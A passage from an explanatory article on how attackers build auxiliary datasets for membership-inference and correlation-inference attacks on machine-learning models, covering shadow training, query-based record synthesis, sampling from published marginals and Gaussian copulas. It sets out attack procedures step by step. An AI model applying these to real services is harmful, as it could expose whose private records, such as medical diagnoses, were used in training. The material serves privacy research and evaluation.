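# Building auxiliary datasets for attacks on machine-learning models: synthesis from the model, sampling from published statistics, and similar public data

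## Why does an attacker need data like the target's?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A hospital might train one on patient records to help choose treatments, and a shop might train one on purchases to decide who gets a coupon. The owner normally keeps the training records private but lets other people use the model, often through a paid online service. But the model's outputs can reveal something about those records. Depending on the attack, an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set, build a working copy of the model, reconstruct images that resemble the training images, or infer an attribute that somebody wanted to keep hidden.

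Many attacks on a machine-learning model (the target model) need an auxiliary dataset, which is a set of records that resemble the target's training data. Some attackers already have such records. Others can search for inputs that the target classifies confidently, sample artificial records from published statistics, or download a similar public dataset.

### A classifier for shoppers

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the standard worked example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They took a year of shopping histories from a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and reduced each shopper's history to 600 yes/no features, each recording whether the shopper had bought a particular product. That gave 197,324 records. They clustered the shoppers into groups with similar habits, 100 groups in the hardest version, and the target model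 had to predict a shopper's group, or "purchase style", from the 600 features. To train the target, they uploaded 10,000 randomly chosen records to Google's Prediction API, a commercial service that built models from customers' data.

From then on they had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to the model and read its outputs but not see its parameters. Google did not even disclose what type of model it had built. For each shopper, the model outputs a prediction vector of 100 probabilities, one per purchase style, that add up to 1.

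Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a record and access to a model, whether that record was in the model's training set. Records in the set are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the whole record, so they learn only one bit from the attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the dataset reveals the diagnosis. For a list of groceries, membership hardly matters. The idea is older than its use on machine-learning models. NIST traces it to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic statistics, which Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) date to 2008 in *Inference Attacks*, a survey of the field.

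### Why members look different

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training records, usually over many passes through the same data. The error on those records therefore tends to be lower than the error on new records from the same population. When the gap is large, the model is overfitted. The Google shopper model was badly overfitted. It predicted the right style for 99.9% of its training records but only 65.6% of other shoppers.

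That gap alone is enough for a crude attack. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model gets the style right, and "non-member" otherwise, will be correct for 99.9% of members and 34.4% of non-members, or about 67% of the time if there are equal numbers of each. The prediction vector also shows how spread out the probabilities are, which Shokri and colleagues measured using normalised entropy, −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where n is the number of classes and pᵢ the probability of class i. It is 0 when all the probability is on one class and 1 when every class is equally likely. In the models they attacked successfully, both accuracy and normalised entropy differed visibly between members and non-members.

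Overfitting is not the only cause of a model's vulnerability. One model that Amazon's service built from the same shoppers' data had 100% accuracy on training records and 50.4% on others, a wider gap than Google's, yet the attack worked better against Google's model. The number of classes seems to matter too. When Shokri and colleagues sorted the shoppers into 2 styles instead of 100, the attack did no better than guessing. But that model also generalised far better, with 98.4% accuracy on new shoppers, so the effect of having fewer classes is hard to separate from the effect of less overfitting. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) later found that some image classifiers were 100 times more vulnerable than others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

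### Shadow training

Suppose the attacker sends in a shopper's record and gets back a probability of 0.93 for one style. To judge whether that shopper was in the training set, the attacker needs to know what this model typically returns for members and for non-members. The attacker cannot learn that from the target without knowing of any members. The simplest attack in the literature, introduced by Yeom and colleagues, compares the model's error on the record with a fixed threshold. In NIST's description, the threshold is the average error on the training records. The model's owner can easily compute that figure, but an outsider has to get it, or a substitute, from somewhere else.

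The attacker therefore needs data to produce outputs whose correct label, member or non-member, is already known. Shokri and colleagues produce them by training imitations of the target, which they call shadow models, on records the attacker chooses. In the shopper case, the procedure works as follows.

1. Collect auxiliary records in the target's format, each with a purchase style attached. For each shadow model, draw 10,000 records as a training set and another 10,000 as a test set, with no record in both. Different shadow models may share records. Shokri and colleagues keep the target's own training records out of all of them, which they regard as the worst case for the attacker.
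2. Train each shadow model in the way the owner trained the target. An attacker who knows the algorithm and the architecture can copy them, and an attacker who knows only that the owner used Google's service can pay for the same service. The shopper experiment used 20 shadow models.
3. Query every shadow model with its own training set and label the outputs "in". Query it with its test set and label those outputs "out". Twenty shadow models yield 400,000 labelled prediction vectors.
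4. Sort these vectors by the true purchase style of the record and train one attack model per style. An attack model is a classifier that takes a prediction vector and returns "in" or "out". There are 100 of them here, each with about 4,000 examples on average. They can be small: Shokri and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units.
5. Send the shopper's record to the target, once, and pass the resulting prediction vector to the attack model for that shopper's style.

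The attack uses a separate model for each class because prediction vectors differ greatly between classes, whether or not a record was in the training data. When a class is easy to predict, for example, members and non-members both get confident predictions.

The attack model learns the difference between "in" and "out" entirely from the shadow models, without any labelled outputs from the target. The attacker assumes that the same difference holds for the target. Shokri and colleagues openly assume that similar models, trained on fairly similar records with the same service, behave in similar ways. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

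### What has to match

The auxiliary data supply the training and test sets in step 1, and every later step depends on those sets. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) divides the attack into three phases, the first of which is developing a shadow dataset that mirrors the private data. Wu and colleagues call the shadow training set the key to an effective attack model.

The input format is the easiest requirement to meet. The auxiliary records must have the same 600 features, with the same possible values, as the target's data. Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this format.

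The distribution of the features is harder to match. Real shoppers buy products in combinations, and the target uses those combinations to tell one style from another. If the auxiliary shoppers bought at random, a shadow model would have no general pattern to learn and could fit its training records only by memorising them one at a time. Its outputs for "in" and "out" records would then probably differ much more than the target's do, and the attack models would put the boundary between the two in the wrong place.

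In this example, each auxiliary record also needs a class label that matches the target's definition of that class. The classes are purchase styles produced by a clustering procedure, so nobody can identify a shopper's style just by looking at their purchases. The obvious solution is to send each auxiliary record to the target and use the predicted class as the label, which takes one query per record.

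Class proportions matter because there is one attack model per class. If a class is rare in the auxiliary data, its attack model has very little to learn from. If a class is much more common there than in the private data, the shadow models will fit it differently than the target model does. Shokri and colleagues found that the attack was generally less precise on classes with more training records.

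The shadow training sets should also match the target's training set in size. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the share of images the attack labeled as members that really were members fell from 78% to 71% as the target's training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 images. An attacker who trained shadow models on far fewer records than the target used would see a larger difference between members and non-members than the target shows.

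The attacker also needs a lot of data. NIST says shadow training generally takes a lot of resources and requires many samples from the distribution. In the shopper experiment, about 177,000 records remained after setting aside the target's training and test sets. The 20 shadow models used 20,000 records each, or 400,000 in total, so shoppers' records had to be reused across shadow models.

*ImpMIA* (2025) reports that researchers who test attacks usually assume the attacker knows the architecture and training settings, has a pool of records from the same distribution as the training data, and knows what fraction of the pool was used for training. It describes such knowledge as rarely available in practice. That seems right for an outsider attacking a commercial service, but less obviously right for a competitor in the same trade or a hospital attacking another hospital's model.

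### Three sources and what each presumes

Shokri and colleagues proposed three ways to obtain the auxiliary data, and they differ mainly in what the attacker must know beforehand.

- Model-based synthesis presumes query access to the target and knowledge of the input format, and nothing else: the attacker searches for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence and keeps them as artificial records.
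- Statistics-based synthesis presumes facts about the population, in the simplest case the marginal distribution of each feature (how often shoppers buy each product, ignoring all the other products), and the attacker draws artificial records from those figures.
- "Noisy real data" presumes a comparable dataset of real records, similar to the private one but not drawn from quite the same population.

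Synthesizing data from the model requires many queries to the target before the attack itself begins. Shokri and colleagues say that an attacker who uses published statistics or similar public data needs only one query, for the record under test.

In the experiments, "noisy real data" meant real location records, separate from the target's, in which the researchers had altered 10% or 20% of the features at random. They did this to simulate an attacker whose data come from a slightly different population, or from uneven sampling of the same one. In practice, an attacker is more likely to find a public dataset from another shop, city or hospital than a scrambled sample of the target's own population. Wu and colleagues list different data with the same or a similar distribution as a separate fourth source. Their example is federated learning, where several parties jointly train one model but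 each keeps its own records, so a dishonest participant already has suitable data.

### Scoring an attack

Comparing these sources requires a way to score attacks, and the choice of score matters more than one might expect. Shokri and colleagues attacked the Google model using real shopper records as auxiliary data, and reported a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.994. They tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. With 1,000 of each, those figures imply the following counts.

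| | Flagged as member | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 members | 994 | 6 |
| 1,000 non-members | 69 | 931 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, which here is 994 out of 1,063, or 93.5%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attack flags, 99.4%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack flags, 6.9%. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally common, about 96%.

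These are impressive numbers, but precision depends heavily on how many of the candidates are members in the first place. Writing π for that share, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the formula

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Suppose the attacker runs the same attack on all 197,324 shoppers, of whom 10,000 are members, with both rates unchanged. The attack flags 9,940 members and about 12,900 non-members, so its precision drops to 43%. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that members are far fewer than half of the candidates in most cases where exposure would do harm. Their example is an epidemic in which the members are the patients admitted to one hospital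 and the non-members are everyone else in the city.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a different measure, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Most attacks can return a score instead of a yes or no. The evaluator sets a threshold on that score so that the attack flags at most, say, 0.1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. For the shoppers, 0.1% would mean about 190 non-members wrongly flagged instead of 12,900. The measure does not depend on how common members are.

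It also shows differences between attacks that average accuracy hides. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes one user in a thousand with certainty, and the second gives the attacker almost nothing to act on for any user.

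Real attacks show the same effect. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and got a balanced accuracy of 60%. But of the 1% of images with the lowest error, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest error, the attack guessed "non-member" and was right every time. This is probably because some records are easy to predict. A model makes a confident, correct prediction for a shopper with a very typical basket whether or not that record was in the training set, so low error is weak evidence of membership, while high error is good evidence against it.

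Shadow training as Shokri and colleagues designed it does not solve this problem. In the same comparison, it reached 59.6% balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but found only 0.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, even though its shadow training sets partly overlapped the target's, which if anything helps the attacker. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which uses shadow models to estimate how the output for each record shifts when that record is in the training set, found 8.4% at the same false-positive rate. The attacks that identify people with confidence therefore depend more on the auxiliary data.

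The shopper data look less alarming under this measure, though the newer experiments used a different target. Jebreel and Sánchez trained each shopper model on about half of the dataset, roughly ten times as many records as the Google model had, and reached 94.9% accuracy on new shoppers. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attack using a single threshold for all records found 0.1% of members, the same as random flagging would. The likelihood-ratio attack found 4.5%, which fell to 0.8% once they added stronger measures against overfitting. Carlini and colleagues consider the dataset too simple to be a meaningful privacy benchmark, so it serves better as a convenient example than as a forecast for real shops.

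An attacker also needs auxiliary data to set the strict threshold that a low false-positive rate requires, because an outsider doesn't know the target's members. Jebreel and Sánchez compared thresholds taken from the target's own labelled records, as many evaluations do, with thresholds taken from shadow models. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. On the shopper models, the likelihood-ratio attack's precision fell from 100% to about 90% with the shadow thresholds. On the models with stronger measures against overfitting, it averaged about 58% and varied widely between models.

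## How are records synthesised by querying a classifier?

An attacker who has no records of shoppers or figures about them can still query the target model. Shokri and colleagues designed a procedure that makes artificial records from the model's outputs alone (Algorithm 1 in their paper). They reasoned that records the model classifies with high confidence should be statistically similar to its training data. The procedure is a hill-climbing search that starts from a random record, changes some features at a time, and keeps a change only if the model's probability for a chosen class does not fall.

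### The algorithm line by line

The attacker first picks a class c, such as one of the 100 purchase styles. The target's probability that the current candidate belongs to c is y, and the same probability for the last accepted record is y*. The algorithm also tracks k, the number of features to change at once, and j, the number of rejections in a row.

1. Draw a random record, choosing each feature's value uniformly from all its possible values. For the shopper data this means a coin flip for each of the 600 products. Set y* and j to 0 and k to its maximum.
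2. Send the candidate to the target and read y.
3. If y is at least as high as y*, accept the candidate. The first record always passes, because y* starts at 0.
4. On accepting a candidate, check whether it is good enough to keep. The target must rank c above every other class, and y must exceed a confidence threshold. If both hold, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and return the record as finished if the number is below y. A record with a probability of 0.24 therefore has a 24% chance of ending the search. If it does not, store it as the latest accepted record, update y* and reset j to 0.
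5. If y is lower than y*, reject the candidate and add 1 to j. After too many rejections in a row, halve k, though never below a set minimum, and reset j to 0.
6. Make a new candidate from the last accepted record by changing k randomly chosen features. Flip the yes/no features and draw new random values for any others. Return to step 2.
7. Give up if the search reaches a maximum number of rounds without returning a record.

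Each successful search yields one record, and the attacker repeats the search until the dataset is large enough. Every record comes with a label, c, so the attacker knows each artificial shopper's purchase style. But the attacker has to decide how many records to make for each style, and the search does not reveal how common each style is among real shoppers.

The search varies k so that it can take large steps early and small ones later. A random record has little worth preserving, so changing a fifth of it loses little. Once the record has some of the right products, a change that large would usually make it worse.

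### A run with the shopper settings

For the shopper data, Shokri and colleagues started k at 128, halved it after 10 rejections in a row and stopped halving at 4. They set the confidence threshold at 0.2. The table shows an invented run with these settings for a single purchase style.

| Queries | k | Candidates accepted | Probability of the style at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | random start | 1 | 0.004 |
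| 2–15 | 128 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 16–33 | 64 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 34–57 | 32 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 58–88 | 16 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 89–121 | 8 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 122–156 | 4 | 9 | 0.24 |

Suppose that at query 140 the probability reaches 0.203 and the style becomes the target's most probable class. The random draw is 0.61, which is above 0.203, so the search continues. The draws for two more accepted candidates, with probabilities of 0.214 and 0.228, are also too high. At query 156 the probability is 0.24 and the draw is 0.11, so the algorithm returns the record.

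The invented run ends at 0.24 because that was the average confidence of the records Shokri and colleagues synthesised. That is 24 times the 0.01 that a uniform guess over 100 styles would give, but it leaves 76% of the probability on the other 99 styles, so "high confidence" is a loose description. The figure is low because of the search settings. Each accepted candidate above the threshold has at least a one-in-five chance of ending the search, so few searches reach a much higher confidence.

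### What the records cost

Shokri and colleagues synthesised 30,000 records using an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million in total. These records were enough to train 8 shadow models, compared with 20 in the experiment with real shoppers. They also drew 187,300 records from marginal distributions without querying the target. Making that many with Algorithm 1 would have taken about 29 million queries.

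Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object in *ML-Leaks* that commercial services charge for each query, and that so many queries could alert the provider, who might cut the attacker off before the dataset is finished. Detection seems a bigger problem than cost. At ten cents per thousand, 4.7 million queries would cost about $470. But at ten queries a second they would take more than five days, and almost all would be for strange records that no ordinary customer would send.

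Salem and colleagues also tested a way to use random records that takes far fewer queries. They sent the target 1,000 random records, with no hill climbing, and assumed that its outputs for these would resemble its outputs for non-members. They then set a threshold that only the most confident tenth of the random records exceeded, and called any real record above it a member. On most of their datasets this did only slightly worse than their attacks with shadow models, though it did poorly on some, including a version of the shopper data with 10 styles. Attacks like this one, which use the same threshold for every record, tend to find few members when false accusations must be rare, but an attacker who can accept that may not need synthetic records.

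### The term the search leaves out

To imitate the training data for class c, the attacker wants records drawn from p(x|c), the distribution of records x within that class. Bayes' rule breaks this into parts:

p(x|c) = p(c|x) · p(x) / p(c).

For a fixed class c, p(c) is the same for every record x, so p(x|c) is proportional to p(c|x)p(x). The target's output estimates p(c|x), the probability of the class given the record, but does not include p(x), how often the record occurs in the population. Algorithm 1 in effect treats every possible record as equally common.

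To see how much can go wrong, suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and sells three brands of baby formula. Its classifier uses the brands a customer bought to predict whether they are a parent. Each customer who buys formula buys only one brand.

| Brands bought | Customers | Parents among them | Classifier's probability of "parent" | Share of all parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 850 | 30 | 0.035 | 20% |
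| Exactly one | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0.99998 | 0% |

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of "parent" by a fixed factor for each brand bought. If the three brands sell equally, a factor of about 109 fits the first two rows exactly. The model has no data on customers who buy two or three brands, so it applies the same factor for each extra brand and is most confident about a basket containing all three, which nobody has ever bought.

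If Algorithm 1 ran on this classifier with the 0.2 threshold, changing one feature at a time, about 60% of the artificial parents would have baskets that no real customer has. Four of the eight possible baskets contain two or more brands, so half of the random starts match no real customer, and the algorithm nearly always keeps them after one query. Some of the other searches reach such a basket later. The parents who buy no formula, a fifth of the real ones, would never appear, because 0.035 is below the threshold.

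The same problem probably affects the real shopper data. A record made by 600 coin flips contains about 300 products, and flipping random features keeps the total near 300 on average, unless the target's output happens to favour smaller baskets. If typical shoppers bought 60 of the 600 products, most artificial records would probably contain several times too many.

### Confident predictions for meaningless images

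Anyone can judge by eye how realistic a synthesised image is. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran a search much like Algorithm 1 two years before Shokri and colleagues published theirs. They started from random noise, altered pixel values at random, and kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. Each value initially had a 10% chance of changing in a round, and they halved that rate every 1,000 rounds. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds, although the images looked nothing like digits.

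Their main hypothesis is the argument from Bayes' rule. A classifier that learns only p(c|x) divides the whole input space among its classes. In high dimensions, the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part containing real examples, so a search can end up deep inside that region but far from any real example. A model that also estimated p(x) could mark such an input as implausible.

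In another version of the experiment, though, the search built images from regular patterns, and some had recognisable traces of their class, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search only has to find features that set a class apart, not everything a typical member would have. An artificial shopper would presumably also have some products that distinguish the style and a random assortment of everything else.

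A classifier can also stay confident when a real image has lost most of its content. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studied altered images on which the original classifier still scored 100%. CLIP, a separate model with much broader training, scored only 24% on the altered CIFAR-10 images and 33% on altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where chance was 10%. CLIP scored 61% on the ImageNet images when they were altered with random noise of the same strength, so noise alone does not explain the drop there. A high score from one classifier is therefore weak evidence that anything else would recognise the input.

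### Why unrealistic records may still be useful

The records may still be useful for shadow training. If the shadow models respond to "in" and "out" records roughly as the target responds to members and non-members, it matters little whether the artificial shoppers could exist.

Shokri and colleagues argue that the attack models do not simply learn to recognise confident predictions, even though the attacker selected every record for the target's confidence, because the "in" and "out" records come from the same synthetic pool. Each record was assigned at random to a shadow model's training set or its test set. The attack models therefore have to learn how training on a record changes a model's predictions for it.

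This answer deals with the selection problem but not with the fact that the attacker will eventually test real shoppers. The shadow models might exaggerate the gap between "in" and "out", as with auxiliary shoppers who buy at random. The attack models would then answer "member" only when outputs were unusually member-like. The results fit that pattern, since the attack was nearly as precise as with real shoppers' records but found only about half of the members.

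The records may also reflect quirks of the particular model queried. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters, and gave each one the images evolved against the other. The two agreed on the most likely class for 64% of the images, but both gave that class more than 99% confidence for only 6%. A search like this finds some patterns that any similar model would pick up and some that are specific to the model under attack. Only the shared patterns are clearly helpful for shadow training.

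### Where the search breaks down

In the shopper experiment, the attack's clearest failure was on a few rare classes, purchase styles that each made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set. Some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. Shokri and colleagues explain that the target had too few examples to model these styles confidently, so the search had very few high-confidence records to find. This is a drawback for the attacker, because belonging to a small group is often more revealing than belonging to a large one.

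*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) studies attackers who have records from only some of the target's classes but want to test records from all of them. These attackers rely on public sources or lack the resources to collect a representative sample. An attacker who synthesises records would also lack records from a class if the search found none.

Features with many possible values cause a different problem. Salem and colleagues say that Algorithm 1 works only for binary features, for efficiency reasons, and that its designers confirmed this. The pseudocode allows other types, so the limit is practical. Flipping a wrong yes/no value always corrects it, but a random draw from 100 possible values finds a particular one only 1% of the time. Some formats also have no obvious range to draw from, which is why Salem and colleagues could not generate even their simple random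 records for a census dataset and a collection of news posts.

Images have many such features. There are about 10^180 possible shopper records but about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Shokri and colleagues warned that their search might not find any inputs that a complex classifier of high-resolution images labels with high confidence, though later work suggests that finding such inputs is the easier part of synthesis.

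*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) uses a search close to Algorithm 1 with k fixed at 1. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps the change if the probability of the chosen class rises. Against ViT-B/16, a widely used classifier with 1,000 classes, the search reached a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 queries and 99.6% by the end of the 50,000-query budget, with changes to less than 4% of the pixels. The resulting images were almost entirely black, with scattered coloured dots.

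Algorithm 1 would need fewer queries than that because its threshold was 0.2, not 0.95. But it starts from random values, and random pixels were the least effective of the three starting points that Gupta and colleagues tried. Either way, the attacker would end up with inputs that the classifier labels confidently but that look nothing like photographs. Shokri and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with model inversion, which constructs an input to produce a chosen output. None of the ten resulting images showed a recognisable object.

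Finally, the search depends on the target's probabilities. If a service returns only the most likely class, the attacker can treat the probability of c as 1 when c is the answer and 0 otherwise. For most random starting records this value is 0, and nearly any change leaves it at 0. Because the search accepts ties, it then moves at random until it reaches a record of class c. Rounding has a milder effect. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.01 and 0.04 both become 0.0, so the search can't detect small early improvements. Shokri and colleagues tested both restrictions as defences and found that neither fully prevented membership inference, but they would probably obstruct this search much more than they obstruct the final membership test.

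Some services return more than probabilities, such as counterfactual explanations, which show a user how a small change to their input would alter the prediction. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who collects these explanations along with the model's outputs and trains shadow models on both. Each query then yields an extra record, produced by an explainer that the owner built from the training data. But the experiments queried the service with real records held back from the same dataset, so they do not show how well the attack would work starting from random records.

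### Drawing candidates from a generator

A generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, could supply the missing p(x). If the generator's outputs are distributed like the real population, the attacker can draw candidates from it and keep each one with probability p(c|x), as in step 4 of Algorithm 1, without any hill climbing. The kept records then follow a distribution proportional to p(c|x) · p(x), which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of records in class c. The attacker can use even fewer queries by keeping every candidate and choosing its label at random according to the target's probabilities. This takes one query per record, or 30,000 queries where Algorithm 1 used 4.7 million, and it also produces the classes in roughly the right proportions if the target's probabilities are accurate.

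Nguyen and colleagues suggested that models of p(x) might be harder to fool, but added that the generative models of 2014 could not handle data as complex as ImageNet. Modern image generators can handle such data, and *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) uses generative AI to supply the data for membership inference, copying models and reconstructing their inputs. Its attacks need only black-box access and no dataset from the target's distribution. On image and text models, the paper reports performance comparable to baseline attacks that have access to the target's training data and parameters.

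"Data-free" here means that the attacker does not have to collect a dataset, because the generator has already learned what plausible inputs look like from data its developers collected. This works well for photographs and ordinary text, which are plentiful in public. For the shopper model, the attacker would need a generator that captures which of 600 products people tend to buy together. The obvious way to build one is to train it on shoppers' records, which this attacker does not have.

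## What can be built from published statistics?

An attacker who has no records of individual shoppers may still find statistics about them. Market researchers report what share of households buy a product, statistics offices publish census tables, and researchers summarise their datasets in papers. Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye point out in *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* (2024) that laws such as the EU's AI Act may also require model owners to publish summaries of their training data. Most of these figures are marginal distributions, which describe one feature at a time. An attacker can generate records from them, but has to guess how the features are related.

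### Sampling each feature separately

The simplest method is to draw every feature independently, as Shokri and colleagues did to make artificial shoppers from marginals. If pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of the population with value xᵢ for feature i, a record x with d features appears with probability

q(x) = p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d).

For the shopper data, each artificial shopper is made with 600 weighted coin flips. If 12% of real shoppers buy oat milk, about 12% of the artificial ones will too. The attacker can make as many records as they like without access to the target.

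Unlike hill climbing, independent sampling gives the right average basket size, but not the right spread. If each of 600 products had a 10% chance of being in a basket, the average basket would hold 60 products and nearly all would hold between 40 and 80. Real baskets probably vary more, with some shoppers buying five of the products and others two hundred.

### What independence loses

The standard measure of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the true distribution p with the artificial one, q, by averaging log₂[p(x)/q(x)] over real records. Because q is a product, its logarithm is a sum with one term per feature, and the average works out as

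D(p‖q) = H(X₁) + … + H(X_d) − H(X₁, …, X_d).

Here H is the entropy in bits, −Σ p log₂ p. The loss is the sum of the features' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole record. It is zero only if the features are independent.

Suppose half of all shoppers buy coffee, half buy coffee filters, and 80% buy either both or neither.

| Products bought | Real shoppers | Independent sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
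| Both | 40% | 25% |
| Coffee only | 10% | 25% |
| Filters only | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% |

Each product has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has a joint entropy of about 1.72 bits, so sampling the two independently loses about 0.28 bits. If the 600 products formed 300 such pairs, each independent of the others, the total loss would be about 83 bits. A typical real record would then be about 2⁸³, or 10²⁵, times rarer among the artificial shoppers than among real ones. The two products would match in about 240 of the 300 pairs for a real shopper and about 150 for an artificial one, and an attacker could sample for years without drawing a record with 240 matches.

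The divergence measures how unrealistic the records are, not how badly an attack will do with them. Shokri and colleagues' attack still had a precision of 79.5% with these records, compared with 93.5% with real ones.

### Labels for the artificial records

Each artificial shopper also needs a purchase style as its label, and Shokri and colleagues do not explain how they assigned one. They probably did not ask the target, since they count only one query for an attacker with statistics. Drawing a style at random from the class proportions would require no queries, but the labels would be unrelated to the products, so a shadow model would have no pattern to learn.

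An attacker who knows the marginals within each class, pᵢ(xᵢ|c), can do better by picking a class c and drawing each feature independently from its marginal in that class. This restores any dependence between features that comes from the class. Suppose the classes are two equally common styles of shopper, one in which 89% buy coffee and 89% buy filters, and one in which 11% buy each. Independent draws within each style then produce shoppers who buy both or neither 80% of the time, as in the table. But if people buy filters because they buy coffee, whatever their style, class marginals miss part of the dependence.

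The shopper model would require 60,000 such figures, one for each product in each of 100 styles. Nobody outside the company could publish them, because the styles come from clustering its own customers. Class marginals are a more realistic source for a model that predicts something with a public definition, such as a diagnosis.

The attacker can also ignore Shokri and colleagues' one-query limit and have the target label each record. Labeling all 187,300 of their marginal-based records would take about a twenty-fifth of the queries they used for hill climbing. The labels would show how the target relates products to styles, but the products would remain independent of one another. The target might also assign most of the records to a few styles, since a shopper drawn from overall averages is not typical of any style.

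Creţu and colleagues measured how much such labels reveal. They sampled records from the marginals, had a logistic regression label them, and estimated each input's Pearson correlation with the output. This correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship. With 100 queries the average error was 0.214, compared with 0.584 for random guesses, and further queries helped little. Part of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because in real data an input can correlate with the output partly through its correlation with other inputs, and independent sampling removes that part.

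### How known correlations limit unknown ones

Correlations between features supply some of the information that the marginals leave out. In the coffee example, the correlation between the two products is 0.6. That number and the two marginals determine the whole table, so 300 such correlations would recover all 83 bits. In general, though, 600 products have 179,700 pairs, and the attacker will not find published correlations for most of them.

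Creţu and colleagues study an attacker who knows every variable's marginal distribution and how strongly each input correlates with the output, and who wants to learn how two inputs correlate with each other. That correlation can itself be sensitive. In their example, an outsider learns from a model for scoring depression that patients in the inner city are more likely to have used illegal drugs.

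The attacker can narrow the answer down without using the model. If a and b are the two inputs' correlations with the output, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If each variable is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Two inputs whose correlations with the output are 0.8 and 0.6 lie at angles of about 37° and 53° from it. The inputs are therefore between about 16° and 90° apart, so their correlation with each other is between 0 and 0.96.

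Creţu and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into three equal parts, negative, low and positive, and the attacker has to identify which part contains the correlation. In this example, about two thirds of the possible interval is above 1/3, so the attacker guesses "positive". If the two known correlations are both 0.9, the interval runs from 0.62 to 1, so the attacker can be certain that the answer is "positive".

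### Making data with chosen correlations

To use the model as well, the attacker needs many artificial datasets that match the known figures but differ in the unknown correlation. Building each one requires a valid correlation matrix (a table of the correlations between all pairs of variables) and a way to generate records from it.

The unknown cells can't be filled with arbitrary random numbers because the correlations constrain one another. If two inputs both have a correlation of 0.9 with the output, they cannot have a correlation of −0.9 with each other. Creţu and colleagues adapt a procedure by Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit that enters the known correlations first, then fills in the unknown cells one at a time, drawing each value uniformly from those still possible. Cells filled later have fewer possible values and tend to land near the middle of their range. Creţu and colleagues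 therefore fill in the correlation the attacker wants before the other unknown cells, and put the remaining inputs in random order.

A Gaussian copula then turns the matrix into records:

1. Draw one number per variable from a multivariate normal distribution with the chosen correlations.
2. Convert each number to its percentile. A draw of 1.0, for instance, is at about the 84th percentile.
3. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile in the variable's published marginal. For income, this would be the income that 84% of people fall below.

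The value in column i is xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(zᵢ)), where zᵢ is the normal draw, Φ gives its percentile and Fᵢ is the column's cumulative marginal distribution. Every column has the right marginal, and the columns are correlated. If all correlations are zero, sampling from the copula is the same as sampling each column independently.

The last step can change the correlations. Cutting a continuous number down to yes or no weakens the relationship, so to give coffee and filters a correlation of 0.6, the attacker has to set the normal draws' correlation to about 0.81. Creţu and colleagues correct for this by generating datasets, comparing the resulting correlations with the known ones, moving each setting by half the difference, and repeating.

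A Gaussian copula captures dependence only between pairs of variables. If shoppers bought either none or exactly two of three products, with all four possible combinations equally likely, every pair of products would look independent and the copula would miss the pattern.

### Reading a correlation from the model

The attack trains shadow models on these artificial datasets. In their preprint, Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021) describe the attack's scale and how it works with up to five variables.

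1. Sample 5,000 correlation matrices that match the known values, and make a dataset from each, with as many records as the target's training set.
2. Train a shadow model on each dataset, using the target's algorithm and settings, which the attacker is assumed to know.
3. Send the same 100 artificial records to every shadow model and save the outputs.
4. Train a classifier to predict from a model's 100 outputs whether the correlation in its training data was negative, low or positive.
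5. Send the 100 records to the target and classify its outputs.

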